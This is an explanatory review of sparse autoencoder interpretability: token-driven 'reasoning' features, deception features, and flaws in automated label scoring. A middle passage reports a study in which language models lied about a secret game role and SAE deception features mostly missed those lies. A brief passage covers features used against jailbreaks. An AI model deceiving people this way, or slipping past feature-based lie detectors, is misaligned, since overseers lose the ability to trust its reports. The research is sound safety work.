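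Nonlocality measures how much text affects a feature, which is not quite the same as abstractness. A feature that tracks whether a bracket is still open may depend on a distant token without representing anything abstract. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, instead measured how evenly a feature's activation is spread over different tokens in its top examples, as a rough proxy for its range of vocabulary. In trained models, this spread increased from layer to layer. They argue that the usual measures of SAE quality miss abstractness and that researchers need measures aimed at it.

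### Candidate features for reasoning

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features for one abstract concept, reasoning, in detail. Like earlier researchers, they began by looking for features whose activations differed between texts with and without written-out reasoning. The reasoning texts came from two datasets, one of hard mathematics problems with detailed solutions and one of general questions with the thinking written out. The other texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general text.

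They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them into pieces of 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each piece. They then ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two average activations divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

The 100 highest-ranked features became the candidates for each configuration (a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset). Their average *d* was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well. However, written-out reasoning is full of words such as "wait", "first" and "therefore", and a feature for one of these words could separate the texts just as well as a feature for reasoning.

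#### Injecting the words without the reasoning

To test this possibility, Ma and colleagues:

1. Ranked the tokens, pairs of tokens and triples of tokens that activated each candidate most strongly in the reasoning texts.
2. Inserted a few of them into 500 ordinary texts in eight different ways, such as putting three tokens at the start or replacing random words.
3. Compared the feature's activations with those on 500 ordinary texts without insertions, again using Cohen's *d*.
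4. Classified the feature by whichever way of inserting the tokens had the largest effect.

Three tokens make up less than 5 percent of a 64-token text. The table pools results from the 14 main configurations, which used two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and a version of Llama trained on reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Class | Effect of the inserted tokens | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
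| Token-driven | *d* of at least 0.8 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

Depending on the configuration, 45 to 90 percent of the candidates were at least weakly token-driven, and the average *d* ranged from 0.521 to 1.471. The effect was much smaller in the older Gemma 2 models, where 43 to 56 percent of candidates were at least weakly token-driven and the average *d* was between 0.2 and 0.3. So how strongly a few words can activate a supposed reasoning feature depends a lot on the model and its SAE.

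If activations followed bell curves of equal width, a *d* of 0.8 would mean that a random text with inserted tokens activated the feature more than a random ordinary text 71 percent of the time. At a *d* of 0.2, the figure would be 56 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. A "weakly token-driven" feature therefore responds somewhat to the inserted tokens but may respond mainly to something else.

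Absolute activations are also ambiguous. In one configuration for the larger Gemma 3 model, the insertions raised the average activation from 417 to 550, almost the 558 that Ma and colleagues measured on reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 measured on reasoning text. The averages probably match so closely because of a minority of very high activations.

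Token injection can show that certain words are enough to raise a feature's activation, but not that the feature responds only to those words. A feature that fires on "wait" could also fire on a change of plan that doesn't contain the word. To check for this, a tester has to remove the words while keeping the reasoning.

#### Counterexamples for the remaining features

Ma and colleagues next examined up to 20 context-dependent features from each main configuration, 248 in all. They used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to propose what each feature detects, based on its top tokens and some passages that activated it. Gemini then wrote passages that contain no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not activate it.

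A passage without reasoning counted as a false firing if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a miss if it activated the feature at less than 5 percent of that maximum. The search stopped once it found three false firings and three misses, or after ten rounds of five attempts at each. Most searches needed one or two rounds.

None of the 248 features met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them as something else with high confidence. Another 117 features from Llama 3.1 8B and the Gemma 2 models gave the same result.

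Feature 163 in the smaller Gemma 3 model, a typical case, fired on explanations of how to answer a question, but also on advice to hikers about what they first need to do to cross a mountain pass. Gemini described it as a sentence pattern in which a purpose ("To cross…") is followed by words such as "first" and "then", with "need" or "must". The feature did not fire on paraphrases of the original explanations that lacked this pattern. Another feature responded to words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text, including text about packing china.

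These examples are good evidence against these features' "reasoning" label, but weaker evidence that reasoning is an especially difficult concept, because Ma and colleagues did not run the same search on features with concrete labels. A Michael Jordan feature might also fail if a capable language model knew which tokens activated it and had up to 50 attempts to produce each kind of error.

Some of the counterexamples depend on a narrow definition of reasoning. The passage about china gives a goal and works out what it requires, which many people would call practical reasoning. Some of the paraphrases, on the other hand, lose too much of the original reasoning. One keeps the subject but loses most of the thinking, because it replaces a writer's account of how to choose an answer with a list of ways machine learning helps healthcare. A program can settle disputes about first letters, but the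 tester has to decide what counts as reasoning, and the result can change with that decision.

In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for one reasoning dataset were also in the top 100 for the other, a result that does not depend on Gemini's judgement. A feature for reasoning in general should respond to both mathematics and everyday questions, so many of the candidates must reflect something narrower, such as the subject or style of one dataset.

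Ma and colleagues also amplified three candidate features in the larger Gemma 3 model. None improved its accuracy on two difficult mathematics and science benchmarks, and two of the features reduced it on both. They do not treat this as a test of what the features represent, because adding a word such as "wait" can by itself change a model's performance.

### When the test text lacks the concept

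A feature may not fire because the test text only describes the concept. An informal experiment with randomly sampled features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B shows how easily this happens. For each feature, ChatGPT split the label into five parts and wrote three sentences for each part. The parts of "Einstein", for example, might include German, physics, relativity and fame. About 35 percent of the features fired on all five parts, about a third never fired, and the rest fired on only some.

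Many of the features that never fired seem to have failed because ChatGPT described a pattern without producing it. For a feature that fires on curly braces, it wrote sentences about curly braces that did not contain any. Curly braces are concrete, so these failures don't show that abstract features are harder to activate. The experiment also did not compare abstract labels with concrete ones.

The 35 percent is also hard to interpret. A sentence about experiments in a physics laboratory is related to Einstein but isn't about him. If an Einstein feature fired on it, that would be an error in a near-miss test, but this experiment counted it as a success. The experiment therefore measured how widely a feature responds to topics related to its label, which is different from sensitivity.

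This mistake is harder to notice with abstract labels. The label "uncertainty" fits both "The author was uncertain about the result", which reports uncertainty, and "The result may not hold", which expresses it.

This distinction may explain some of the deception results in *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models a transcript of a game in which the model had a secret role and could win by lying about it. All 38 models lied at least once. Of the SAE features examined for Gemma 2, those labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies, and only one labelled "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably.

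Turning deception features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop the model from lying, but using a feature for bananas could stop it from mentioning bananas. The tasks differed as well as the concepts, so this is not a direct comparison of abstract and concrete features. A model can avoid mentioning bananas by leaving out some words, whereas to stop lying it has to choose a different action.

A lie such as "I am a Snail" (Snail is the name of one of the teams) contains no words about deception. If the features got their labels from stories and news reports about deceivers, they may detect such texts well and still miss lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues did not test this, and their study was preliminary, with between 2 and 30 trials per model. Still, their result matters to anyone who wants to use these features to catch a lying model, because the features would have to respond to lying itself.

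Short texts can cause similar failures. The uncertainty feature with a nonlocality of 5.09 bits draws on the equivalent of 34 tokens, and a ten-word sentence is too short to provide that much context. Tian and colleagues excluded many features from their sensitivity test because shortened excerpts no longer activated them. Lin and colleagues found that as two models processed more of a document, their features' nonlocality rose and then levelled off, so each feature seems to need only a limited amount of context. Testing an abstract label on the same passage at several lengths would show whether a failure to activate comes from a lack of context.

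### When the label is broader than the feature

A labelling model that reads passages containing "forever" can easily name the word's meaning instead of the word itself. *SAEVerbalizer* gives the example of a feature labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states" on Neuronpedia, whose highest activation consistently falls on "forever". Another feature, labelled "energetic social activities and atmospheres", consistently peaks on "lively". A tester who wrote about permanent marriages or crowded parties without using those words could conclude that the features are unreliable, although each responds consistently to its own word.

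In the informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a feature with a more specific subject had a similar mismatch. Its label mentions the historical and political context of Denmark, but the feature fires mostly on text about war, especially the German occupation in the Second World War. Changing the label would correct the mismatch.

A label for an abstract concept can be much broader than the feature it describes. "Eternal states" covers dozens of words, and the feature may respond to only one of them. A label that names one person covers only a few names and descriptions, so it can't overstate the feature's range by nearly as much.

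Feature absorption could also keep an abstract feature from activating on some examples of its concept. Expressions of uncertainty in medical reports, weather forecasts and legal opinions might each have their own feature, and a general uncertainty feature might then fail to activate on them. This is plausible because abstract concepts often include many narrower ones. However, the evidence for absorption comes mainly from features that detect first letters, and Ma and colleagues did not check whether more specific features activated when a paraphrase stopped a candidate feature from activating.

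### When the feature follows words

Even when a feature has a suitable label and a good test, it may respond only to words that often accompany the concept. SAEs have many features tied to particular words. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists 15 features that fire specifically on the word "the" in one layer of a public SAE. It also reports that standard SAE features for exam questions mostly capture grammar, such as parts of speech, and capture less about the question's subject.

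Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why training might favour such features. They represent the model's vector for a piece of reasoning as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait". The vector $\mathbf{g}$, which is spread randomly over $k-1$ other directions, represents everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. In the simplified SAE, which has one feature for each direction, the sparsity penalty λ shrinks every reading by λ/2 and sets any reading smaller than λ/2 to zero.

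Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and λ is 0.6. The reading for the cue falls from 1 to 0.7, so the SAE keeps 49 percent of its squared length. If the varying part is spread over four directions, its typical reading is 0.5, and the SAE keeps about 35 percent of its squared length on average. If it is spread over 100 directions, the typical reading is 0.1, and the SAE keeps about 0.04 percent. The cue and the varying part are equally strong in both cases, but the penalty removes almost all of the varying part when it is spread over 100 directions. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs.

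The argument holds only if reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If every piece of reasoning also shared a direction that meant "this is reasoning", an SAE could keep that direction as easily as the one for "wait". The mathematics shows what would happen if a language model spread the concept thinly across many directions, but only experiments can show whether it does. Ma and colleagues present their mathematical model as motivation for their tests, not as a full account of how SAEs train.

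Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental evidence in *Beyond Token Scale*. They trained standard SAEs on a Qwen model's vectors at individual tokens, and others on its vectors averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. All had 65,536 features and learned from the same billion tokens of text.

The researchers then drew 1,000 random features from each SAE and had a language model judge ten examples that strongly activated each feature. A feature counted as high-level if at least six examples shared a meaning or function that no simple rule about words or formatting could explain. Only 17.2 percent of the features from a standard SAE were high-level, compared with 34.8 percent from an SAE trained to reconstruct chunk averages.

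They also tested features for backtracking, in which a writer abandons one approach and tries another. They selected a feature from each SAE, then rewrote passages to remove cue words such as "wait" while keeping the change of plan. The chunk SAE's feature still detected 66 percent of the rewritten passages, while features from two kinds of token-level SAE detected fewer than 5 percent.

The model's vectors must therefore contain information about backtracking even when the usual cue words are absent. The token-level features missed it, so a bad label or the model's failure to recognise the concept cannot fully explain the problem. However, the researchers chose the features using passages that still contained the cue words, which may have favoured features for those words. Another feature in the same token-level SAE might have done better.

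Features selected for an abstract purpose can depend merely on a token's position. Lin and colleagues examined 25 features that an earlier method had selected to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The features responded very differently to plain harmful requests than to the same requests inside a jailbreak. But 21 of them fired almost exclusively on the first token of the plain request, so they could not have been detecting its harmful content.

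Steering with those 21 features still raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 51 to 91 percent on a type of jailbreak that the researchers had not used to select them. With the four features that did depend on content, the share was 50 percent. Someone who relied on steering alone could have concluded that the 21 features detect harmful intent.

### Evidence that abstract features can work

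Some features with abstract labels have done well, including Ronge and colleagues' features for regret and hypothetical statements, although the activation tests for those two did not include near misses. Concrete features have a good record partly because researchers often demonstrate a method on features whose labels are easy to check. Ma and colleagues selected their features using a contrast that favors common cue words. Comparing the two groups would therefore exaggerate the difference between concrete and abstract concepts. Some concrete labels have also failed under harder tests, as "references to coffee" did on "coffin".

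A concept may also be present in an SAE without having a reliable feature of its own. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared two kinds of deception classifier for Gemma 2 27B, one using the model's internal vectors and the other using its SAE features. The classifiers using SAE features had equal or slightly lower average scores on most datasets, so the SAE had kept most of the useful information about deception, perhaps spread over many features. This is somewhat reassuring for people who want to detect deception, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rely on a single feature's label.

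### How far anyone has measured the difference

Nobody seems to have tested a matched set of concrete and abstract SAE features with the same procedure. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on neurons and found higher sensitivity for descriptions of a word's form than for other descriptions, but many of those other descriptions were of concrete concepts.

In the closest comparison for SAE features, Lin and colleagues repeated the token-injection test on 100 features in the DeepSeek-trained Llama model that fire more often in reasoning than in other text. Features with higher nonlocality tended to respond less to inserted tokens, with correlations between −0.39 and −0.46 across four layers. In a randomly chosen pair of one context-dependent and one token-driven feature, the context-dependent one would have the higher nonlocality 73 to 84 percent of the time.

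They also scored each feature by the fraction of its activation that remained after a paraphrase, minus the fraction that remained after they shuffled the original tokens. For example, a feature that kept 60 percent of its activation after a paraphrase and 90 percent after a shuffle would score −0.3, which suggests that it responds more to words than to meaning. The score tended to rise with nonlocality, but the correlation was only 0.27.

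These results suggest that unreliability is tied more to abstract labels than to features that are themselves abstract. Among features that researchers might all have labelled "reasoning", those that drew on more context were harder to activate with a few words but somewhat more reliable under paraphrase. The least reliable features were those that had abstract labels but depended on little context.

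The evidence is modest, though. At the layer where Lin and colleagues measured paraphrases, token-driven features had an average nonlocality of 4.38 bits (about 21 equivalent tokens), and context-dependent features averaged 4.68 bits (about 26), so the two groups must overlap in nonlocality for many features. All 100 features also came from one model and one broad concept, with no names of people or places for comparison.

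In a fairer test, people would first rate each label for how many wordings it covers and how much context it needs. The tester would then match concrete and abstract features by how often they fire, and write the same number of positive examples and near misses for each feature. Readers who had not seen the activations would check that every positive example expresses the concept rather than describes it. The tester would also measure each feature's nonlocality to see whether failures are related to the abstractness of the label or of the feature.

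## What automatic scores of labels reward and miss

Researchers who label features in bulk also score the labels automatically, because nobody can write test sentences by hand for a million features. One language model writes a label. A second, the judge, uses the label to predict how the feature responds to passages that the first model did not see. Labels that lead to more accurate predictions get higher scores.

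### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The first of these methods, simulation, comes from OpenAI's 2023 work on neurons. The judge reads a label and predicts an activation for every token in a set of passages, usually a mixture of top-activating examples and random text. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the prediction and a bar marks an average, the score is the correlation between the two:

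$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. The scale doesn't matter, so a judge that predicts half of every activation still gets 1.

Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* summarises an experiment in which OpenAI's researchers adjusted directions in a model's vector space to raise this score. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147, while the adjusted directions averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5 percent of neurons. When researchers choose directions for their scores, a high score is weak evidence that a direction matters to the model, because the direction may just suit the test.

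Simulation is slow because the judge must produce a number for each token. Paulo and colleagues replaced it with simpler questions. They argue that a good label should above all separate text that activates a feature from text that doesn't, because SAE features are inactive on almost all text. In detection, the judge picks out the whole passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

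Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes in labels. Suppose a feature fires on "the" in legal contracts, and its label is "the word 'the'". The label does well in fuzzing, because the judge can check whether the markers are on "the", but badly in detection, because nearly every English passage contains the word. The label "legal contracts" would do well in detection but give the judge little help in checking the markers.

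Both tests cost less than a fifth as much as the cheapest version of simulation. EleutherAI, the research group that developed them, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The cheaper tests don't seem to produce worse scores. When people rated how well 81 labels fit 700 passages, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

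Yes-or-no questions lose information about how strongly a feature activates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* constructed 80 artificial features and gave each two labels. Both labels correctly described which scenes activate the feature, but one swapped the scenes that activate it strongly with those that activate it moderately. A scoring method called DAME gave the correct label the higher score for all 80 features, and a method that grades strength in steps did so for 67. Yes-or-no methods, including one modelled on fuzzing, did so for at most 22, as expected, because both labels imply the same answers to a yes-or-no question. If a feature fires strongly on the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly on other landmarks, a label that reverses the two could therefore score just as well in detection as the correct one.

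### The choice of negatives

Detection uses passages that activate the feature (positives) and passages that don't (negatives). If the judge rejects a positive, the feature has fired on text that its label doesn't cover, which counts against the feature's specificity. If the judge accepts a negative, the concept is present but the feature hasn't fired, which counts against its sensitivity. Paulo and colleagues swap these two terms because they treat the label as the detector and the feature's firing as what it should detect.

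The choice of negative examples can determine a label's score. Suppose a feature fires only on basketball, and a judge who makes no mistakes sees 50 passages about basketball and 50 negatives, on which the feature is inactive. The table compares a label that is too broad with the correct one.

| Inactive passages | Accuracy with "sport" | Accuracy with "basketball" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unrelated to sport | 100% | 100% |
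| 25 unrelated, 25 about tennis | 75% | 100% |
| 50 about tennis | 50% | 100% |

With unrelated negatives, nothing separates the two labels. Against tennis, "sport" does no better than a coin toss.

Random negatives are nearly always of the first kind. If 2 percent of all passages are about sport and 0.2 percent are about basketball, about one in 50 random negatives will be about sport, so the label "sport" scores about 99 percent. Yet the feature fires on only 10 percent of the passages about sport, which is its sensitivity under that label.

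Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, address this by using negatives that resemble the activating text but don't activate the feature, so the judge has to tell similar texts apart. For a basketball feature, a negative could be a report of a tennis match. They found that these negatives refute labels more effectively. The negatives also expose biases in existing labelling methods, which tend to produce labels that are too broad and to overlook features that respond to several things.

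They also split each label into separate components instead of using a single phrase, and revised it repeatedly with a tree-based search. Both changes improved the labels. The label for a Michael Jordan feature that also responds to the Middle East, for example, could have one component for each topic. A tester could then refute one component and keep the other, whereas a single phrase that covered both would have to be vague.

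The harder negatives in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* are passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction fires. Each feature gets up to 50 of these, along with up to 50 positives from across its activation range and 50 random negatives. Two language models from different developers write the labels, and each judges only the other's, so a label can't score well just because a model is better at interpreting its own wording.

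A correct label can score low against similar text because of a fault in the SAE. When the "starts with S" feature fails to fire on "short", a judge given the correct label will predict that it fires, and the label loses a point. A score on hard negatives also doesn't measure the error rate on ordinary text, which contains far fewer of them, so results on hard and ordinary negatives are best reported separately.

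### Four scores for one label

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single score with four. It tests labels on text that a language model writes from the label, and on natural passages that the model rates as expressing the concept clearly, partly or not at all. It discards the passages rated "partly".

| Measure | What it compares | Claim it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Activations on text written from the label and on random natural text | Sensitivity, on written text |
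| Responsiveness | Activations on natural passages with and without the concept | Sensitivity, on natural text |
| Purity | The share of the strongest activations that fit the label | Specificity |
| Faithfulness | The model's output with the feature at different strengths | Effect on output |

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. Each pair has one passage that contains the concept and one that doesn't, and $A$ is the share of pairs in which the passage with the concept has the higher activation. The score is $|2A - 1|$, which is 1 when activation separates the two groups perfectly and 0 when it does no better than chance. Ties should count as half. SAE features have zero activation on most text, and if ties counted as losses, a feature that never fired would have $A = 0$ and get a perfect score.

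Purity is the average precision. The tester ranks the passages by activation and moves a cutoff down the list. If $p_j$ is the share of passages above cutoff $j$ that contain the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all the concept's passages that are above it,

$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Responsiveness and purity can differ widely on the same passages. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 passages contain the concept. The feature activates most strongly on ten passages without the concept, and next most strongly on the ten with it. Each passage with the concept still activates the feature more strongly than 980 of the 990 passages without it, so $A$ is 0.99 and responsiveness is 0.98. Purity is only 0.33, because the ten highest activations are all on unrelated text. Purity also falls when the feature misses part of the concept, so it doesn't measure specificity alone.

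To score faithfulness, the researchers generate text with the feature set to zero and to several other strengths. If the concept appears in a share $R_0$ of the outputs at zero and $R_{\max}$ at the best setting, the score is $(R_{\max} - R_0)/(1 - R_0)$, or zero if no setting increases the share. An increase from 10 to 55 percent would give a score of 0.5.

Comparing the scores helps locate a fault. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". It scores high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity, probably because few of the natural passages mention trouser belts, so little in them contradicts the label, whereas a language model writing sentences from the label will mention trouser belts often. For another feature, the label captures the main concept, but low purity shows that the feature also responds to other things.

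Puri and colleagues also compared their measures with simulation, using an earlier project's labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity. The 10 percent with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average in clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average in purity. The earlier project had trained its labelling model on labels chosen for their simulation scores, which probably led the model to write labels that do well only on simulation.

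These measures still depend on the judge. GPT-4o rated about 243,000 passages as unrelated to a label and about 20,000 as clear examples of it. GPT-4o mini, the smaller model that Puri and colleagues used for most of their work, gave the same rating to 93 percent of the first group and 79 percent of the second. It therefore rated about 16,000 of the unrelated passages as at least somewhat relevant, slightly more than the number of clear examples it identified. Some of these 16,000 will have received the middle rating, which FADE discards, but any that remain make features look less specific than they are.

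### Training the labelling model on activations

A score can also serve as a training signal. *SAEExplainer* (2026) does this with a labelling model that reads no example passages. It is a version of the language model under study, and its prompt contains a placeholder. The researchers add the feature's decoder direction to the model's vector at the placeholder, scaled to match that vector's length. They then:

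1. Trained the model to reproduce existing labels from Neuronpedia.
2. Had it write several candidate labels for each of a new set of features.
3. Had another language model write texts from each candidate, and scored the candidate by the highest activation that any of its texts produced.
4. Trained the labelling model to prefer the highest-scoring candidate to a lower-scoring one.
5. Repeated steps 2 to 4 with the improved model.

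The table shows what percentage of the texts written from a label activated the feature, for two layers of each language model. Neuronpedia's default labels come from GPT-4o mini. The middle column gives the better of the results from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Model and layer | Default label | Best other label | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first | 21.0 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, second | 27.8 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
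| Llama 3.1 8B, first | 33.9 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second | 27.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, first | 37.6 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, second | 16.2 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

Activation feedback clearly helps. SAEExplainer was trained only to imitate the default labels in its first stage, yet its final labels scored 16 to 27 points higher than the defaults in five of the six layers and 10 points higher in the other. The table's results are also discouraging for labels in general, since even the best method produced text that activated the feature less than 60 percent of the time.

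Both the reward and this measure favour narrow labels, because texts written from a label test only whether the feature fires when the label applies (sensitivity), not whether it also fires on other text. One feature's label started as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it activated the feature. After two rounds of training, the label was about shipbuilding and commissioning, "particularly for ships of the Royal Navy", and all of its texts activated the feature. This last label would get a perfect score even if the feature also fired on American and French ships.

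Rewarding the highest activation instead of the average adds to this tendency, because one successful text is enough for a high score. A label that lists many possible triggers lets the writing model combine them in one text. SAEExplainer's label for a programming feature names the Dart language, two of its files, a class and two other terms. A sentence containing most of them reached an activation of 135.5, compared with a maximum of 80.6 among the stored examples. To find out whether such a label is too narrow, a tester would have to sample texts where the feature fires, as detection does, and check how many the label covers.

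### Scores from untrained networks

Better negatives and separate measures make a score more informative about the label, but they don't show whether the feature reflects anything the language model has learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on language models that had learned nothing.

They used the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. One version kept the trained vectors for each token and randomised everything else, and another used the models as they were before training. They then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels with fuzzing.

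For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The scores differed more for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference for a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. Scores for the control were close to chance, so the method does give low scores when there is nothing to find.

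The control suggests that the other scores come from regularity in the input. Even a randomised network starts from the same vector each time the word "Tuesday" occurs, and enough of this regularity survives for an SAE to find it. A feature that fires on "Tuesday" can then get an accurate label and a high score, although the network has not learned what the word means. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve a sparse structure already in the text, or may strengthen or create one. They do not settle which explanation is correct.

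This is why they argue for measuring abstractness. In trained models, the spread of a feature's activation over different tokens widened from layer to layer. In the randomised models, it was usually narrower and did not widen in this way. An SAE whose features mostly detect single words can therefore get a similar average score to one whose features respond to a wider range of text. People usually hope to find the second kind in a trained model.

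However, a wide spread alone isn't evidence of abstraction, because the spread was also consistently wide for the meaningless control, whose features fire on arbitrary tokens. The measure becomes useful together with a good label score, since a feature that fires on many different tokens and still has an accurate label must be responding to something other than a single word. The nonlocality measure from Lin and colleagues could serve a similar purpose.

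One answer in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reports that several interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the labelling and scoring method. Their explanation is compatible with the paper's main conclusion. The labels for the randomised models may be correct, but their scores are not evidence of learned computation.

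### Scores from partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. They trained three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change.
- The soft-frozen decoder has directions that can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
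- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, so training can change only each feature's threshold and the decoder.

In the interpretability test, GPT-4o mini labeled 200 random features, using up to 15 top-activating passages for each. A separate copy of the model then sorted 50 activating and 50 random inactive passages, so guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The best baseline, the soft-frozen decoder, scored 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures).

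The table shows the other main results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. "Concept detection" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature. "Fact editing" measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, without altering other facts about it.

| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
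| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches trained SAEs on every test, although Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the baselines match them. The soft-frozen decoder comes closest in fact editing, and the frozen decoder comes closest in concept detection. Across two language models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 41 of 60 comparisons on these two tasks and in all 30 comparisons of variance explained. The researchers ran the interpretability test only once, so it is unclear whether the gap of two or three points would persist in repeated runs.

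The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can still turn a feature a long way towards something meaningful. A stricter version with a minimum similarity of 0.95, which limits the free component to 0.31, partly answers this objection, because it still scored 0.64 on concept detection and 0.68 on fact editing.

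The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for judging labels, because the interpretability score tests only when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. The encoder could learn freely in the two decoder baselines. With the frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7, so random firing patterns do much worse than learned ones on average. Some still get good labels, perhaps partly because a vague label can score well when the negatives are random text. Repeating the comparison with similar text as negatives would show whether the trained SAE's small lead over the soft-frozen decoder grows.

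In a separate experiment with 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, three of four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions. Nearly all the directions they recovered were among the most frequent. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43 percent. On Gemma's real activations, however, the frozen baselines came as close to TopK as to the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three baselines alongside it.

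### What a high score supports

A high detection or fuzzing score against random text is evidence only that the label helps a judge recognise text that activates the feature, in the kind of text that was sampled. That is enough for browsing features or choosing some for closer study. The label may still be too broad, and OpenAI's researchers warned that even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

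Similar negatives are the most valuable addition, because they test whether a broad label should be narrower. Positives from every part of the activation range also matter. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top examples were better at rejecting inactive text but lost accuracy faster on weak activations. A test that used only strong activations would have missed that loss of accuracy.

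If a label still scores badly, the intruder test from Paulo and Belrose can help show whether the problem is the feature or its label, since the judge never sees a label. A feature with a high intruder score and a low label score probably needs a better label. A language model's scores on the test had a correlation of 0.83 with the human judges' scores.

Comparisons between whole SAEs need further checks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that an average score over randomly chosen features can hide a few uninterpretable ones that fire very often. Suppose that 990 features each score 0.9 and fire on 0.1 percent of tokens, while ten each score 0.55 and fire on 20 percent. The plain average is 0.90, but weighting each feature by how often it fires gives 0.67.

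Small differences in score between SAEs may also be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the measures in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Two of them failed several of his checks at their usual settings, and the others' scores also varied when he reran them on the same SAE.

Such numbers are easier to interpret alongside a random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* uses one to test whether separate training runs find the same features. With limited computing power, reconstruction could appear to have stopped improving while the similarity between runs was within 1.5 percent of the value for random directions.

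None of these additions would show what a feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was 0.6. Across features, fuzzing scores had a slight negative correlation with a score for how well a label describes the effect of changing the feature.
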